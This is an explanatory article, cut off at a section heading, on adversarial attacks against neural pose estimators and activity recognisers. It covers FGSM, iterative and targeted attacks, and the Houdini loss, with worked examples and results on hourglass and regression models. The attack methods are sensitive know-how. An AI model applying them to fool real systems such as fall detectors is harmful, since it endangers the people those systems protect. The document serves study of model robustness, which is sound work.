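# Adversarial examples in human pose estimation and activity recognition

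## What does a pose estimator compute, and what is an adversarial example?

A human pose estimator takes a photograph or video frame and returns the position of each of a person's joints, such as the wrists, elbows and knees. Researchers call these points keypoints or joints, and the full set for one person, connected by lines that represent bones, is a skeleton. Animators and sports analysts use skeletons directly. Skeletons can also be the input to an activity recogniser, which takes a sequence of them and names what the person is doing, such as drinking, hugging or falling down. Many authors call activity recognition "action recognition".

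Almost all current pose estimators are neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image, computed to cause an error, can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Pose estimators share this weakness. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, presented what they describe as the first successful adversarial attacks on a deep pose model. Such an attack can make a pose estimator report a standing person as lying down, and any activity recogniser that uses its output then works from the wrong skeleton.

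### From pixels to an activity label

The stacked hourglass network from *Stacked Hourglass Networks for Human Pose Estimation* (Newell, Yang and Deng, 2016) is a good worked example, partly because later attack studies often use it. The input is a colour crop centred on one person and resized to 256 × 256 pixels, which gives 196,608 numbers between 0 and 255. The network shrinks this grid in stages to 4 × 4, where even a small filter spans the whole body, and then enlarges it to 64 × 64. The full network has eight of these hourglasses in a row, and each refines the estimate of the one before.

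The output is a stack of heatmaps, one 64 × 64 grid per joint. Each cell holds a score for how likely the joint is to be there, and the highest-scoring cell gives the predicted position. Each cell corresponds to a 4 × 4 block of input pixels. To recover some of the lost precision, Newell and colleagues shift the prediction a quarter of a cell towards the best-scoring neighbour before converting it back to the original image's coordinates.

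Training also uses the heatmaps. For every annotated joint, the target is a grid with a small Gaussian bump centred on the true position, and the network learns by reducing the mean squared difference between its own grid and the target. This difference is the loss, and an attacker can increase it instead.

For video, the estimator runs on every frame, and the recogniser then works on the sequence. *Revisiting Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reduces each heatmap to three numbers, the joint's coordinates (x, y) and its top score c, which saves most of the storage and loses little accuracy. It uses these numbers to redraw a Gaussian bump for each joint, scaled by c, and stacks the resulting maps along the time axis. A network with three-dimensional filters (two dimensions for space and one for time) classifies the stack. In one of the paper's comparisons,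 the input covers 48 frames of 56 × 56 cells each.

The older and still common alternative keeps the coordinates and treats the skeleton as a graph. *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Yan, Xiong and Lin, 2018) introduced the best-known version, ST-GCN. The network learns patterns across a graph in which every joint at every time step is a node, and edges connect nodes that are neighbours in the body or in time.

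Neither kind of recogniser receives any pixels. Duan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since changes of background and lighting drop out. The same property means that, once a skeleton is wrong, the recogniser has no picture of the person with which to correct it. (Duan and colleagues also built a variant that takes the video frames alongside the skeletons.)

### Other ways to build a pose estimator

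Some pose estimators use direct regression, which outputs joint coordinates instead of heatmaps. Toshev and Szegedy's *DeepPose* (2013), the first deep network for pose estimation, works this way. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepPose as an image network that condenses the picture into 4,096 features, followed by a small network that turns those features into an (x, y) pair for each joint. For 13 joints, that makes 26 numbers, compared with the hourglass's 53,248 heatmap scores. A heatmap can also carry information that a coordinate pair cannot, such as a second, weaker peak on the other wrist.

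Most real images contain more than one person, and pose estimators handle this in two main ways. Top-down systems detect people first. In *Simple Baselines for Human Pose Estimation and Tracking* (Xiao, Wu and Wei, 2018), a separate detector draws a box around each person. The system then crops the box, resizes it to 256 × 192 pixels and computes heatmaps of 64 × 48 cells for that person alone. Bottom-up systems first produce one heatmap per joint for the whole image, so the left-wrist heatmap, for example, has a peak for every left wrist in view. They then group the peaks into people. Some use a predicted field of arrows that run along the limbs, while others predict a tag for each joint and group joints whose tags are close.

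Shah and colleagues note that top-down systems tend to be more accurate but slower because the pose network runs once per person. An attacker can also target either the person detector or the pose network, and if the detector misses a person, that person gets no skeleton. More recent single-stage systems such as YOLO-Pose predict people and their keypoints in one pass.

The methods described so far locate joints in the image plane. A 3D estimator also predicts depth, which a single photograph does not determine because many 3D skeletons have the same 2D projection. A common workaround is to find the 2D joints first and then regress each joint's depth relative to the others. The 3D model that Shah and colleagues test works this way. Depth cameras avoid the problem by measuring distance.

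### Three measures of error

The usual measure for a single person in 2D is PCKh, the percentage of correct keypoints with a tolerance tied to the size of the head. If $p_i$ is the predicted position of joint $i$, $q_i$ its true position, $h$ the head size and $N$ the number of visible joints, then

$$\text{PCKh} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\lVert p_i-q_i\rVert \le 0.5\,h\big),$$

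where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take a person whose head measures 60 pixels. The tolerance is 30 pixels, so a wrist 29 pixels off counts as correct and a wrist 31 pixels off counts as wrong. A wrist 300 pixels off counts as exactly as wrong as the one at 31.

On clean images, the hourglass network scores 90.9 overall. It scores 98.2 on the head, 87.1 on the wrist and 83.6 on the ankle, so the far ends of the limbs are harder to locate even without an attack.

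Models start from different clean scores, so raw drops are hard to compare. Shah and colleagues therefore report relative PCKh, the score under attack as a percentage of the clean score. A model that falls from 90 to 18 has a relative PCKh of 20. A lower relative PCKh means the model is less robust. For attacks that aim to produce a particular pose, they also measure PCKh against that pose, and a high score means the attack worked.

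Object Keypoint Similarity, or OKS, replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one. Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, give it for two skeletons $P$ and $Q$ as

$$\text{OKS}(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lVert p_i-q_i\rVert^2}{2s^2\kappa_i^2}\right)}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for a visible joint and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the scale of the person in the image, and $\kappa_i$ is a constant that sets how strict the score is for joint $i$. Identical skeletons score 1. With a scale of 100 and a constant of 0.1, the denominator in the exponent is 200, so an error of 10 pixels gives $e^{-0.5}$, about 0.61, and an error of 20 pixels gives $e^{-2}$, about 0.14. If the same person stood farther away, at a scale of 50, an error of only 10 pixels would lower the joint's score to 0.14.

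OKS can compare two predicted skeletons without a human annotation. Mroczek and Kepski use it during their attack to measure how far the skeleton from the altered frame has moved from the one from the clean frame, whatever the true pose was. In ordinary benchmarks, one of the two skeletons is the annotation, and the main score is an average precision over ten OKS thresholds.

For 3D output the standard measure is the mean per joint position error, MPJPE:

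$$\text{MPJPE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert P_i-Q_i\rVert,$$

with $P_i$ and $Q_i$ now points in space and the result usually in millimetres. The 3D model in the study by Shah and colleagues scores 60 on Human3.6M, a motion-capture dataset, so its joints lie about six centimetres from their true places on average. It is a plain mean, and one joint 600 millimetres off among nine perfect ones would also give 60.

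### The datasets

Four datasets supply most of the images and videos for these experiments.

- MPII has about 25,000 images of people in a wide range of activities, with about 40,000 annotated people; researchers score results on it with PCKh.
- COCO has more than 200,000 images and 250,000 people with labelled keypoints, many of them in groups, and uses OKS.
- Penn Action has 2,326 sports videos in 15 action classes, with 13 keypoints marked in every frame, so the same clips can test both the skeleton and the activity label.
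- NTU RGB+D, from Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *NTU RGB+D*, has 56,880 clips of 60 actions, among them staggering and falling down, with the 3D positions of 25 joints; the extension in *NTU RGB+D 120* (2019) doubles the classes to 120 and has more than 114,000 clips.

The 3D skeletons in the NTU dataset come from a Kinect depth sensor, so an experiment that alters those skeletons directly does not change any camera image. The 40 people in the original set were filmed indoors and were between 10 and 35 years old, much younger than the elderly people whom fall detectors mostly monitor.

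### What counts as an adversarial example

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, describe an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Classifiers err far more often on adversarial images than on images with ordinary noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

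Written as a formula, in the form that Cisse and colleagues use, the attacker looks for the image $\tilde{x}$ near the original $x$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\tilde{x}=\underset{\tilde{x}:\ \lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\,y\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct output, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\tilde{x}-x$ the perturbation. The condition under the arg max is called the budget. It allows every pixel to change at once, but no pixel value to change by more than ε. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of at most about 3% of the full range. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in most of their experiments because they judged that people would see such changes as slight noise, if they noticed them at all.

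The meaning of an ε value depends on the pixel scale. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 1, where an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range. Shah and colleagues also test an ε of 0.25, but on a scale of 0 to 255, where it is a quarter of a single brightness step.

An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails because the classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a pose is a set of positions and can be wrong by any amount. Mroczek and Kepski therefore report how much OKS drops and set no threshold for success, while most earlier work counts the joints whose error exceeds the PCKh tolerance.

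An untargeted attack only has to make the output wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce an output the attacker chose, such as a particular posture from a pose estimator or a particular label from an activity recogniser. Researchers who attack classifiers often target the class that the network rates least likely, which is a demanding test. There is no least likely pose, so Shah and colleagues instead use a real pose from the validation set, picked at random from those that score a PCKh of 0 against the pose in the image.

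Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has no such access. In the strict black-box setting that Mroczek and Kepski adopt, the attacker can only submit images and observe the final keypoints, without confidence scores. Szegedy and colleagues had found that a perturbation computed on one network could fool another trained on different data, so a black-box attacker can also compute a perturbation on their own model and transfer it to someone else's.

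### The gradient sign methods

To carry out a white-box attack one has to solve the maximisation above, at least roughly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, that takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ has one entry for each pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether raising that value would increase or decrease the loss. FGSM uses only the signs, adding ε to pixel values with a positive entry and subtracting ε from those with a negative one. Backpropagation, the procedure already used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one pass.

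The step follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. A small perturbation $\eta$ increases the loss by about $\sum_j g_j\eta_j$, where $g_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value $j$. If no $\eta_j$ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every $\eta_j$ has size ε and the same sign as $g_j$, which increases the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_j|g_j|$.

This sum also explains why tiny changes suffice. If the $n$ gradient entries have an average size $m$, the loss grows by $\varepsilon mn$, so the effect increases with the number of pixels even though the budget per pixel stays fixed. Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total on the order of $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For the 196,608 values of the hourglass input, the aligned perturbation changes the loss about 440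 times as much as random noise does, as long as the straight-line approximation holds.

It holds only so far. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest perturbation that works. Kurakin and colleagues improved on it by taking many small steps and computing a fresh gradient after each one. Papers on pose estimation call this the iterative gradient sign method, IGSM:

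$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{k+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_k),y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the clipping function keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and, for ε = 8, ten steps. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, a single FGSM step halved their classifier's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε. The iterated version lowered accuracy more than the single step did for any ε below 48.

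Both methods have a targeted form. The attacker replaces the correct output $y$ with the desired output $y^t$ and subtracts the step where the untargeted form adds it, so that the loss with respect to the target shrinks:

$$x' = x-\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),y^t)\big).$$

For a heatmap model, $y^t$ is a set of heatmaps with peaks where the attacker wants the joints to be. The attacker can't use PCKh as the loss because it counts the joints whose error is within a tolerance. The count stays the same as a joint's error grows from 10 pixels to 20 and changes only when the error crosses the tolerance, so it provides no gradient to follow. Attackers usually use the training loss instead, although Cisse and colleagues designed their Houdini loss to track the count more closely.

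Shah and colleagues found that targeted attacks worked best with smaller steps, between a ninth and a seventh of ε, compared with between a third and a half of ε for untargeted attacks. They name each attack by its type and number of steps, so IGSM-U-10 is an untargeted attack with ten steps and IGSM-T-100 is a targeted attack with a hundred.

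## How does a small change to the pixels produce a different posture?

The gradient sign methods increase or decrease a loss, but the loss does not determine where a joint ends up. A heatmap model places each joint at its highest-scoring cell and ignores the other cells, apart from the quarter-cell correction. A joint therefore stays where it is until a different cell has the top score, then jumps to that cell.

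### A worked example with one wrist

The numbers in this example are invented. An hourglass network receives a 256 × 256 crop of a person whose head measures 30 pixels. In the left-wrist heatmap, the cell on the left wrist scores 0.80. The cell on the right wrist, 30 cells away, scores 0.60 because the two wrists look alike. Each cell is 4 pixels wide, so the wrists are 120 pixels apart in the crop. An attacker adds a perturbation that lowers the score at the left wrist by 0.11 and raises the score at the right wrist by 0.11.

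| Input | Score at the true wrist | Score at the false spot | Reported left wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.80 | 0.60 | Correct |
| Perturbation at half strength | 0.745 | 0.655 | Correct |
| Perturbation at full strength | 0.69 | 0.71 | 120 pixels away |

At half strength, the perturbation changes the scores but not the predicted skeleton. At full strength, the model places the left wrist on the right one, an error eight times the PCKh tolerance of 15 pixels.

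The attacker only has to close a gap of 0.20, and the linear sum from the previous section gives an idea of how little each pixel must contribute. The crop has 196,608 pixel values, and with ε = 8 each can change by up to 8 steps. If one step in one pixel value shifts the gap by an average of 0.00000013, then pushing every value in the helpful direction closes the gap completely. Random noise of the same strength would close less than 0.001 of it. (The real network is not linear, so this is only a rough guide.)

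The top cell stays on top if no cell's score changes by as much as half the gap between the two highest scores. In *Improving Robustness for Pose Estimation via Stable Heatmap Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove a more refined condition, in which a change at the top cell counts much more than a change anywhere else. Their experiments covered hands and ordinary disturbances such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, so they are not evidence about attacks. But the paper describes the same failure. On difficult images, several regions of the heatmap have similarly high scores, and a slight change in the input moves the keypoint from one peak to another.

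Zhang and colleagues also point out that the Gaussian bumps used in training leave the top cell scoring only slightly higher than its neighbours. This makes it easy to shift the prediction to the next cell, but in this example that moves the joint only 4 pixels, which is well within tolerance. To change the posture, an attacker needs a competing cell much farther away.

### Direct regression slides where a heatmap jumps

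A direct regression model outputs a pair of numbers for the left wrist instead of choosing between competing cells, and a small perturbation changes those numbers slightly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the full perturbation moves the predicted wrist 24 pixels to the right. At half strength it moves the wrist about 12 pixels, and at quarter strength about 6, as long as the network behaves roughly linearly over that range. The predicted wrist moves continuously as the perturbation grows, and becomes wrong by PCKh when it crosses 15 pixels.

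When a model regresses joint coordinates directly, every step of an attack changes the output, which helps the attacker. The training loss also measures the distance between the predicted and true coordinates, and PCKh applies a threshold to that same distance. Shah and colleagues suggest this is one reason the direct regression model in their study was easier to attack than most heatmap models.

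Their second reason concerns the kind of error that results. A heatmap can only return a position inside its grid, while a regressed coordinate can take any value, including one outside the image. In their example images, the attacked hourglass network predicts wrong poses that a person could still adopt, while some of the poses from the attacked direct regression model are anatomically impossible.

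Some models combine the two designs. The model in *Numerical Coordinate Regression with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Nibali, He and colleagues, 2018) keeps the heatmap but predicts the average position of its cells, weighted by their scores. In the wrist example, if the two peaks were the only cells with any score, the average would lie 51 pixels from the true wrist on the clean image and 61 pixels on the attacked one. The attack would move the predicted wrist 10 pixels instead of 120, but the clean prediction would already be badly wrong. Nibali and colleagues argue that this does little harm in practice because training penalises stray peaks, so the network learns not to produce them, but they did not test their model against attacks.

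### Why the training loss is an imperfect guide

Because PCKh provides no gradient, attackers usually use the gradient of the training loss instead. In a heatmap model, this loss depends on every cell, but the reported position depends almost entirely on the cell with the highest value.

Nibali and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small heatmaps. One has a single bright cell in the right place. The other matches the Gaussian target almost perfectly, but its brightest cell is slightly misplaced. The second has the lower squared error but gives the worse position. *Heatmap Distribution Matching for Human Pose Estimation* (2022) makes the same point about training in general. A network can reduce the total error by fitting cells other than the brightest one better, so a falling loss does not guarantee more accurate joints.

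Researchers still treat this as an open problem. *RSPose* (Keles, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that the background dominates the total loss in a 64 × 48 heatmap, where one cell is on the joint and 3,071 are background. The usual remedy is a Gaussian bump, which makes some neighbouring cells partly positive and lowers the ratio of background to positive cells to about 17 to 1. In the paper's comparison, the bump raised one model's average precision from 67.7 to 75.8.

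These three papers are about training, but an attacker who increases the same loss faces the same mismatch. If the target in the wrist example is simplified to 1 at the true wrist and 0 everywhere else, the attack that swaps the two peaks increases the summed squared error by only 0.20. Raising the other 4,094 cells from 0 to 0.1 would increase it by about 41, roughly 200 times as much, without moving the predicted wrist.

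A gradient attack would start differently, because the derivative of the squared error with respect to a cell's score is twice the difference between the score and its target. The derivative is 1.2 at the false spot, −0.4 at the true wrist and 0 at an empty background cell, so the first step pushes mainly on the false peak, which is what the attacker wants.

A problem arises later, once some joints have moved. Suppose the wrist now scores 0.20 at its true position and 0.90 at the false one. PCKh already counts this wrist as wrong, so moving it further can't lower PCKh, yet its derivatives have grown to −1.6 and 1.8. Suppose the head still scores 0.95 at its true position and 0.05 at its highest-scoring false position. Its derivatives are only −0.1 and 0.1. Because the same perturbation affects all the joints, most of it now goes into increasing the wrist's error, and the head barely moves.

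### The Houdini loss

Cisse and colleagues designed the Houdini loss to avoid this mismatch. They use the term "task loss" for the measure that the attacker really wants to affect. For one joint under PCKh, the task loss $\ell$ is 0 if the predicted position is within half a head size of the true one and 1 otherwise.

Let $g(x,y)$ be the score that the network gives the true position $y$ on image $x$, and $g(x,\hat y)$ the score of a rival position $\hat y$. The difference between them is the margin:

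$$\delta = g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y).$$

The predicted joint stays at the true position while δ is positive and jumps to the rival position when δ becomes negative. The error is therefore a step function of δ, flat on both sides, with no useful gradient.

Houdini replaces the step with a slope. It compares the margin with a random number γ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and multiplies the probability that γ exceeds the margin by the task loss:

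$$\ell_H = \Pr_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[\delta<\gamma\big]\cdot \ell(\hat y,y) = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{\delta}^{\infty}e^{-v^2/2}\,dv\right)\ell(\hat y,y).$$

In the wrist example, the attack changes δ from 0.20 to −0.02 and the probability from 0.42 to 0.51. The position jumps between these two points, but the loss rises smoothly.

The task loss is constant once the attacker has fixed the rival, so only the probability needs differentiating. The derivative of the integral with respect to its lower limit is minus the integrand at that limit:

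$$\frac{\partial \ell_H}{\partial \delta} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\delta^2/2}\,\ell(\hat y,y).$$

The margin rises with the true position's score and falls with the rival's, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x \ell_H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\delta^2/2}\,\ell(\hat y,y)\,\Big(\nabla_x g(x,\hat y)-\nabla_x g(x,y)\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the direction that raises the value at the rival position and lowers the value at the true position, with equal weight on both and zero weight on all other cells. An attacker can compute the whole expression with ordinary backpropagation and use it in any gradient-based attack.

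The factor in front of the brackets sets how much each joint contributes, and it varies much less between joints than the influence of the squared error does. The factor is about 0.31 for the wrist that has already moved, with scores of 0.20 and 0.90, and about 0.27 for the head that has not moved, with scores of 0.95 and 0.05. A joint that is still correct therefore has almost as much influence on the perturbation as one that is already wrong.

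The attacker still has to choose the rival. On a clean image the network's own prediction is usually correct, so its task loss is 0 and the whole gradient vanishes. Cisse and colleagues therefore take the highest-scoring position that lies more than half a head size from the true one:

$$\hat y=\underset{\tilde y:\ \lVert\tilde p-p\rVert>0.5h}{\arg\max}\; g(x,\tilde y),$$

where $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the coordinates of the true and the candidate position. In the wrist example, this rule skips the high-scoring cells right next to the true wrist and selects the false spot at 0.60. The tolerance of PCKh enters the attack here, and it is the reason the perturbation doesn't go into moving joints by a harmless cell or two.

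An earlier method, the structured probit loss, also smooths the error with random noise. It adds noise to all the network's weights and averages the resulting errors, which takes hundreds to thousands of runs of the network for every step. Houdini adds noise to a single number, the margin, and needs one run per step.

Cisse and colleagues also stress that Houdini never exceeds the task loss, because a probability is at most 1, and that it approaches the task loss as the score of the wrong prediction grows. An attacker who drives Houdini up therefore drives the real error up too. This holds only when $\hat y$ is the network's actual prediction. At the start of a pose attack, $\hat y$ is only a rival to that prediction, and in the wrist example Houdini is 0.42 while the real error is still 0.

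### How well Houdini worked on an hourglass network

Cisse and colleagues attacked a stacked hourglass network on 3,000 validation images from MPII, once with Houdini and once with the mean squared error. They did not use the sign of the gradient or set a maximum change per pixel. Each step moved the image a fixed distance of 0.1 along the gradient, and the attack continued until it converged or had run for 300 iterations. They then measured how large the perturbation had become, using what they call perceptibility:

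$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i-x_i)^2\right)^{1/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels. This is a typical change per pixel, whereas ε is a maximum, so the two can't be compared directly. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a perceptibility of 0.0048 would be about 1.2 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Attack | Perceptibility when PCKh reaches 50 | Perceptibility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, mean squared error | 0.0048 | 0.0093 |
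| Untargeted, Houdini | 0.0037 | 0.0048 |
| Targeted, mean squared error | 0.0050 | 0.0089 |
| Targeted, Houdini | 0.0049 | 0.0079 |

In the untargeted attack, the final perturbation was about half as large with Houdini as with the squared error. Houdini also brought PCKh down to 0 within about 100 iterations, while the squared error did not bring it close to 0 in 300. This fits the argument about joints that are already wrong, although the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

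The comparison at the end of the attack is somewhat generous to Houdini, because a perturbation tends to grow with every iteration and an attack that never reaches its goal keeps iterating. The column for a PCKh of 50 is a fairer comparison because both attacks have done the same damage at that point. Houdini's perturbation is 23% smaller there, a real but modest difference. The two conference reviewers of the paper by Cisse and colleagues had similar doubts. One read the image results as showing that the two losses perform about equally, and the other saw no huge difference.

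So the squared error is a usable guide for an attacker, and most later work has kept it. Its weakness is mainly near the end of the attack, when only the joints that are hardest to shift are still predicted correctly. Mroczek and Kepski guide their attack by OKS instead, without a training loss or gradients.

Cisse and colleagues also report the attack's progress on a single image. The PCKh fell from 81.25 to 0 after 55 iterations, with a perceptibility of 0.0063. The starting score is what 13 correct joints out of 16 would give.

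The skeletons these attacks produced still looked plausible. Their errors were imprecise positions, confused left and right limbs, and joints taken from several different people, all of which pose estimators also produce on clean images. In one of Cisse and colleagues' additional examples, the person appears to face the opposite way. The choice of rival probably explains much of this. The rival is the network's highest-scoring position outside the tolerance, which for a left wrist is often a real wrist.

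This also limits what we can infer about posture from a PCKh of 0. If an untargeted attack swaps the left and right limbs of a standing person, most joints count as wrong, but the skeleton still shows someone standing. To test whether an attacker can turn one posture into another, researchers have to choose the second posture in advance.

### Making the estimator report a chosen posture

To produce a chosen posture, the attacker raises the score at each joint's chosen position until it is the highest for that joint. This is usually harder than raising the second-highest score to first place. In the wrist example, the false position started at 0.60, only 0.20 below the top score. If the chosen posture puts the wrist above the head, where the image shows only sky and the score is 0.02, the gap is 0.78, almost four times as large. The perturbation has to create a peak where there was none, and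 do so for all the joints with the same set of pixels.

Cisse and colleagues tested this by making the network swap the annotated poses of the people in two images. In one pair, a perturbation that they describe as imperceptible made the network report a standing person as horizontal and a horizontal person as standing. They did the same in another pair with a standing and a sitting person.

These example images prove that such swaps are possible on this network, but the paper gives no success rate for standing to horizontal or for any other pair of postures. It also says that the difficulty depends on how similar the two poses are, but doesn't measure the effect. The numbers in the table above are averages over all the targeted attacks. They show that a targeted attack can put half of the joints in their chosen places with a perturbation about as small as the untargeted squared-error attack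 needs to displace half of them.

Houdini has almost no advantage over squared error in targeted attacks (0.0049 against 0.0050 at the halfway point). A likely reason is that squared error is a better guide when there is a target. The attacker reduces the difference from a set of target heatmaps, and if that difference reached zero, every joint would be exactly where the attacker wanted it. An untargeted attack that increases the squared error has no such end point.

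Shah and colleagues measured the success of targeted attacks on several models. Their targets were the randomly chosen real poses described earlier, with a PCKh of 0 against the original pose. In the earlier workshop version of the study, they specify that the original is the pose the model predicts on the clean image. Whether or not the later version uses the same definition, no joint starts out at its target position by chance, so the attack's score against the target comes from the perturbation.

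A PCKh of 0 requires every joint to be misplaced by more than half a head size, but the posture can stay the same. For example, a standing pose shifted sideways by more than that distance would also score 0. The results therefore show how precisely an attacker can place joints, but give much less evidence of how often standing becomes sitting or lying.

The targeted attacks needed more and smaller steps than the untargeted ones, with each step changing pixel values by about 1 brightness level at ε = 8. Shah and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack can take large steps because almost any direction that increases the loss will do, whereas a targeted attack has to find an image, within the same budget, on which the network produces one particular pose. Every pixel value moves by the full step each time, so a large step can easily carry the image past the region where the network produces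 that pose.

They ran the standard targeted attack for 20 iterations, where 10 were enough for the untargeted one, and they did not carry out a single-step version because it was too weak to be useful. After 20 iterations, target PCKh was 60.5 on an hourglass network with eight stacks and 66.3 on one with two. After 100 iterations at ε = 8, it was about 90, so roughly nine out of ten joints were within half a head size of the place the attacker had chosen. (Another passage in the same paper puts it at almost 100%.)

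A targeted attack that falls short of its target still badly distorts the original pose. Shah and colleagues report a relative PCKh of about 10 after 20 targeted iterations, compared with about 5 after 10 untargeted ones. The two attacks are about equally harmful to a system that only needs the right skeleton, but the joints that don't reach their target positions could matter to an attacker who needs one specific activity label.

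The heatmaps show where the remaining errors come from. After targeted attacks on the eight-stack hourglass, Shah and colleagues often found two Gaussian bumps in the same heatmap, one at the true joint and one at the target. Both had nearly the same shape as the bumps in heatmaps from clean images. The attack had added a peak without removing the old one, so the reported position depended on which was slightly higher, much as in the invented example.

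### One step, ten steps and a hundred

The number of iterations mattered more to these attacks than the choice of loss. With ε = 8, the least affected model still had a relative PCKh of about 75 after a single untargeted step, but only about 20 after ten. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, so the extra damage came entirely from recomputing the gradient at each step.

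After 100 iterations at the same budget, relative PCKh fell below 5 on all the models that Shah and colleagues tested, even though the models differed considerably in how well they resisted short attacks. As ε increased, the models' results grew closer together in untargeted attacks but further apart in targeted ones.

The squared-error loss may partly explain why a single-step attack is so weak against a pose estimator. Its gradient at each heatmap cell is proportional to the error there, so it is exactly zero on a perfectly predicted heatmap and reflects only a few small errors on a well-predicted one. The single-step method takes the sign of this faint gradient and changes every pixel value by the full 8 levels, even where the gradient is close to zero and its sign means little. An iterative attack starts from the same gradient but takes smaller steps. By the second or third iteration,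 some false peaks have grown, the errors are larger, and the gradient points much more clearly at the cells that matter. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and the experiments did not isolate the effect.

Iterative attacks also have an advantage over single-step attacks because the competing joint positions change during the attack. The position with the second-highest score on the clean image may be hard to raise further, while another position's score rises quickly once the image has changed slightly. A single-step attack uses only the gradient at the starting image, but an iterative attack can adjust its direction at each step and, with the Houdini loss, can also select a new competing position each time.

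For ε = 8, the rule that Kurakin and colleagues used to attack image classifiers gives ten iterations, which Shah and colleagues cite as enough to break a classifier completely. Attacks on the pose estimators that Shah and colleagues tested often needed up to 100. A test that stops after one iteration, or even ten, can therefore make a pose estimator look considerably safer than it is.

More iterations also require more computation. Each one needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so running 100 iterations on every frame of a 25-frame-per-second video would take 2,500 forward and backward passes per second of footage. This is manageable for someone altering a stored recording, but it is a lot of computation for someone altering a live camera feed. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so Mroczek and Kepski's gradient-free attack starts each frame with the perturbation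 from the previous one.

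## Which model designs and which joints fail first?

Shah and colleagues compared designs mostly using untargeted attacks with ten iterations, because 100 iterations defeated every pose estimator they tested.

### Six designs on the same images

The study tests six designs on MPII validation images, with the same cropping and preprocessing for all. Shah and colleagues used the original developers' trained networks where these had been released. They trained the others themselves and made sure that each came within 5% of its published accuracy.

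DeepPose regresses coordinates, and the other five models produce heatmaps. Two of these are stacked hourglass networks, one with two hourglasses and one with eight. The attention hourglass also models how neighbouring image regions relate. The Deeply Learned Compositional Model (DLCM) has five hourglasses. The first and last predict joints, the second and fourth predict bones, and the middle one predicts larger groupings of body parts. Chained prediction finds the joints one at a time, using the heatmaps it has already produced to find the next.

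| Model | Output | Relative PCKh after ten untargeted steps, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DLCM | Heatmaps for joints and bones | 21.6 |
| Hourglass, eight stacks | Heatmaps | 18.5 |
| Hourglass, two stacks | Heatmaps | 15.6 |
| DeepPose | Coordinates | 6.8 |

Shah and colleagues suggest that DLCM does best because it builds in the structure of the skeleton, but even its score falls by almost four-fifths. The models rank in roughly the same order under different types of attack.

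The evidence that modelling bones helps is thin. DLCM and the eight-stack hourglass differ by only 3.1 points, and the study tested only one trained network of each design. In the same study's breakdown by joint, the eight-stack hourglass has a higher relative PCKh than DLCM on seven of the eight joint types. The study does not state the ε for that breakdown, so the settings may differ. But if the order of the top two depends on the settings, it is weak evidence for any benefit from modelling bones.

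Going from two hourglasses to eight made the network more robust, but the attacker's choice of loss mattered more. Each hourglass produces its own set of heatmaps, and an attacker can aim at the last set or at all of them. In 20-step targeted attacks aimed at the last set, target PCKh was about 6 points lower on the eight-stack network than on the two-stack one. Aiming at all the sets raised it by 12.5 points, to 73.0, on the eight-stack network and by 14.2 points, to 80.5, on the two-stack one. Under this second attack, the two-stack network was even easier to steer than DeepPose and chained prediction, which were otherwise the weakest models.

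According to Shah and colleagues, this is because an error in an early hourglass carries through to the final skeleton, and because the early heatmaps provide a stronger gradient back to the image. DLCM also has intermediate outputs, but they report this kind of attack only for the two plain hourglass networks.

### Are heatmap models really more robust?

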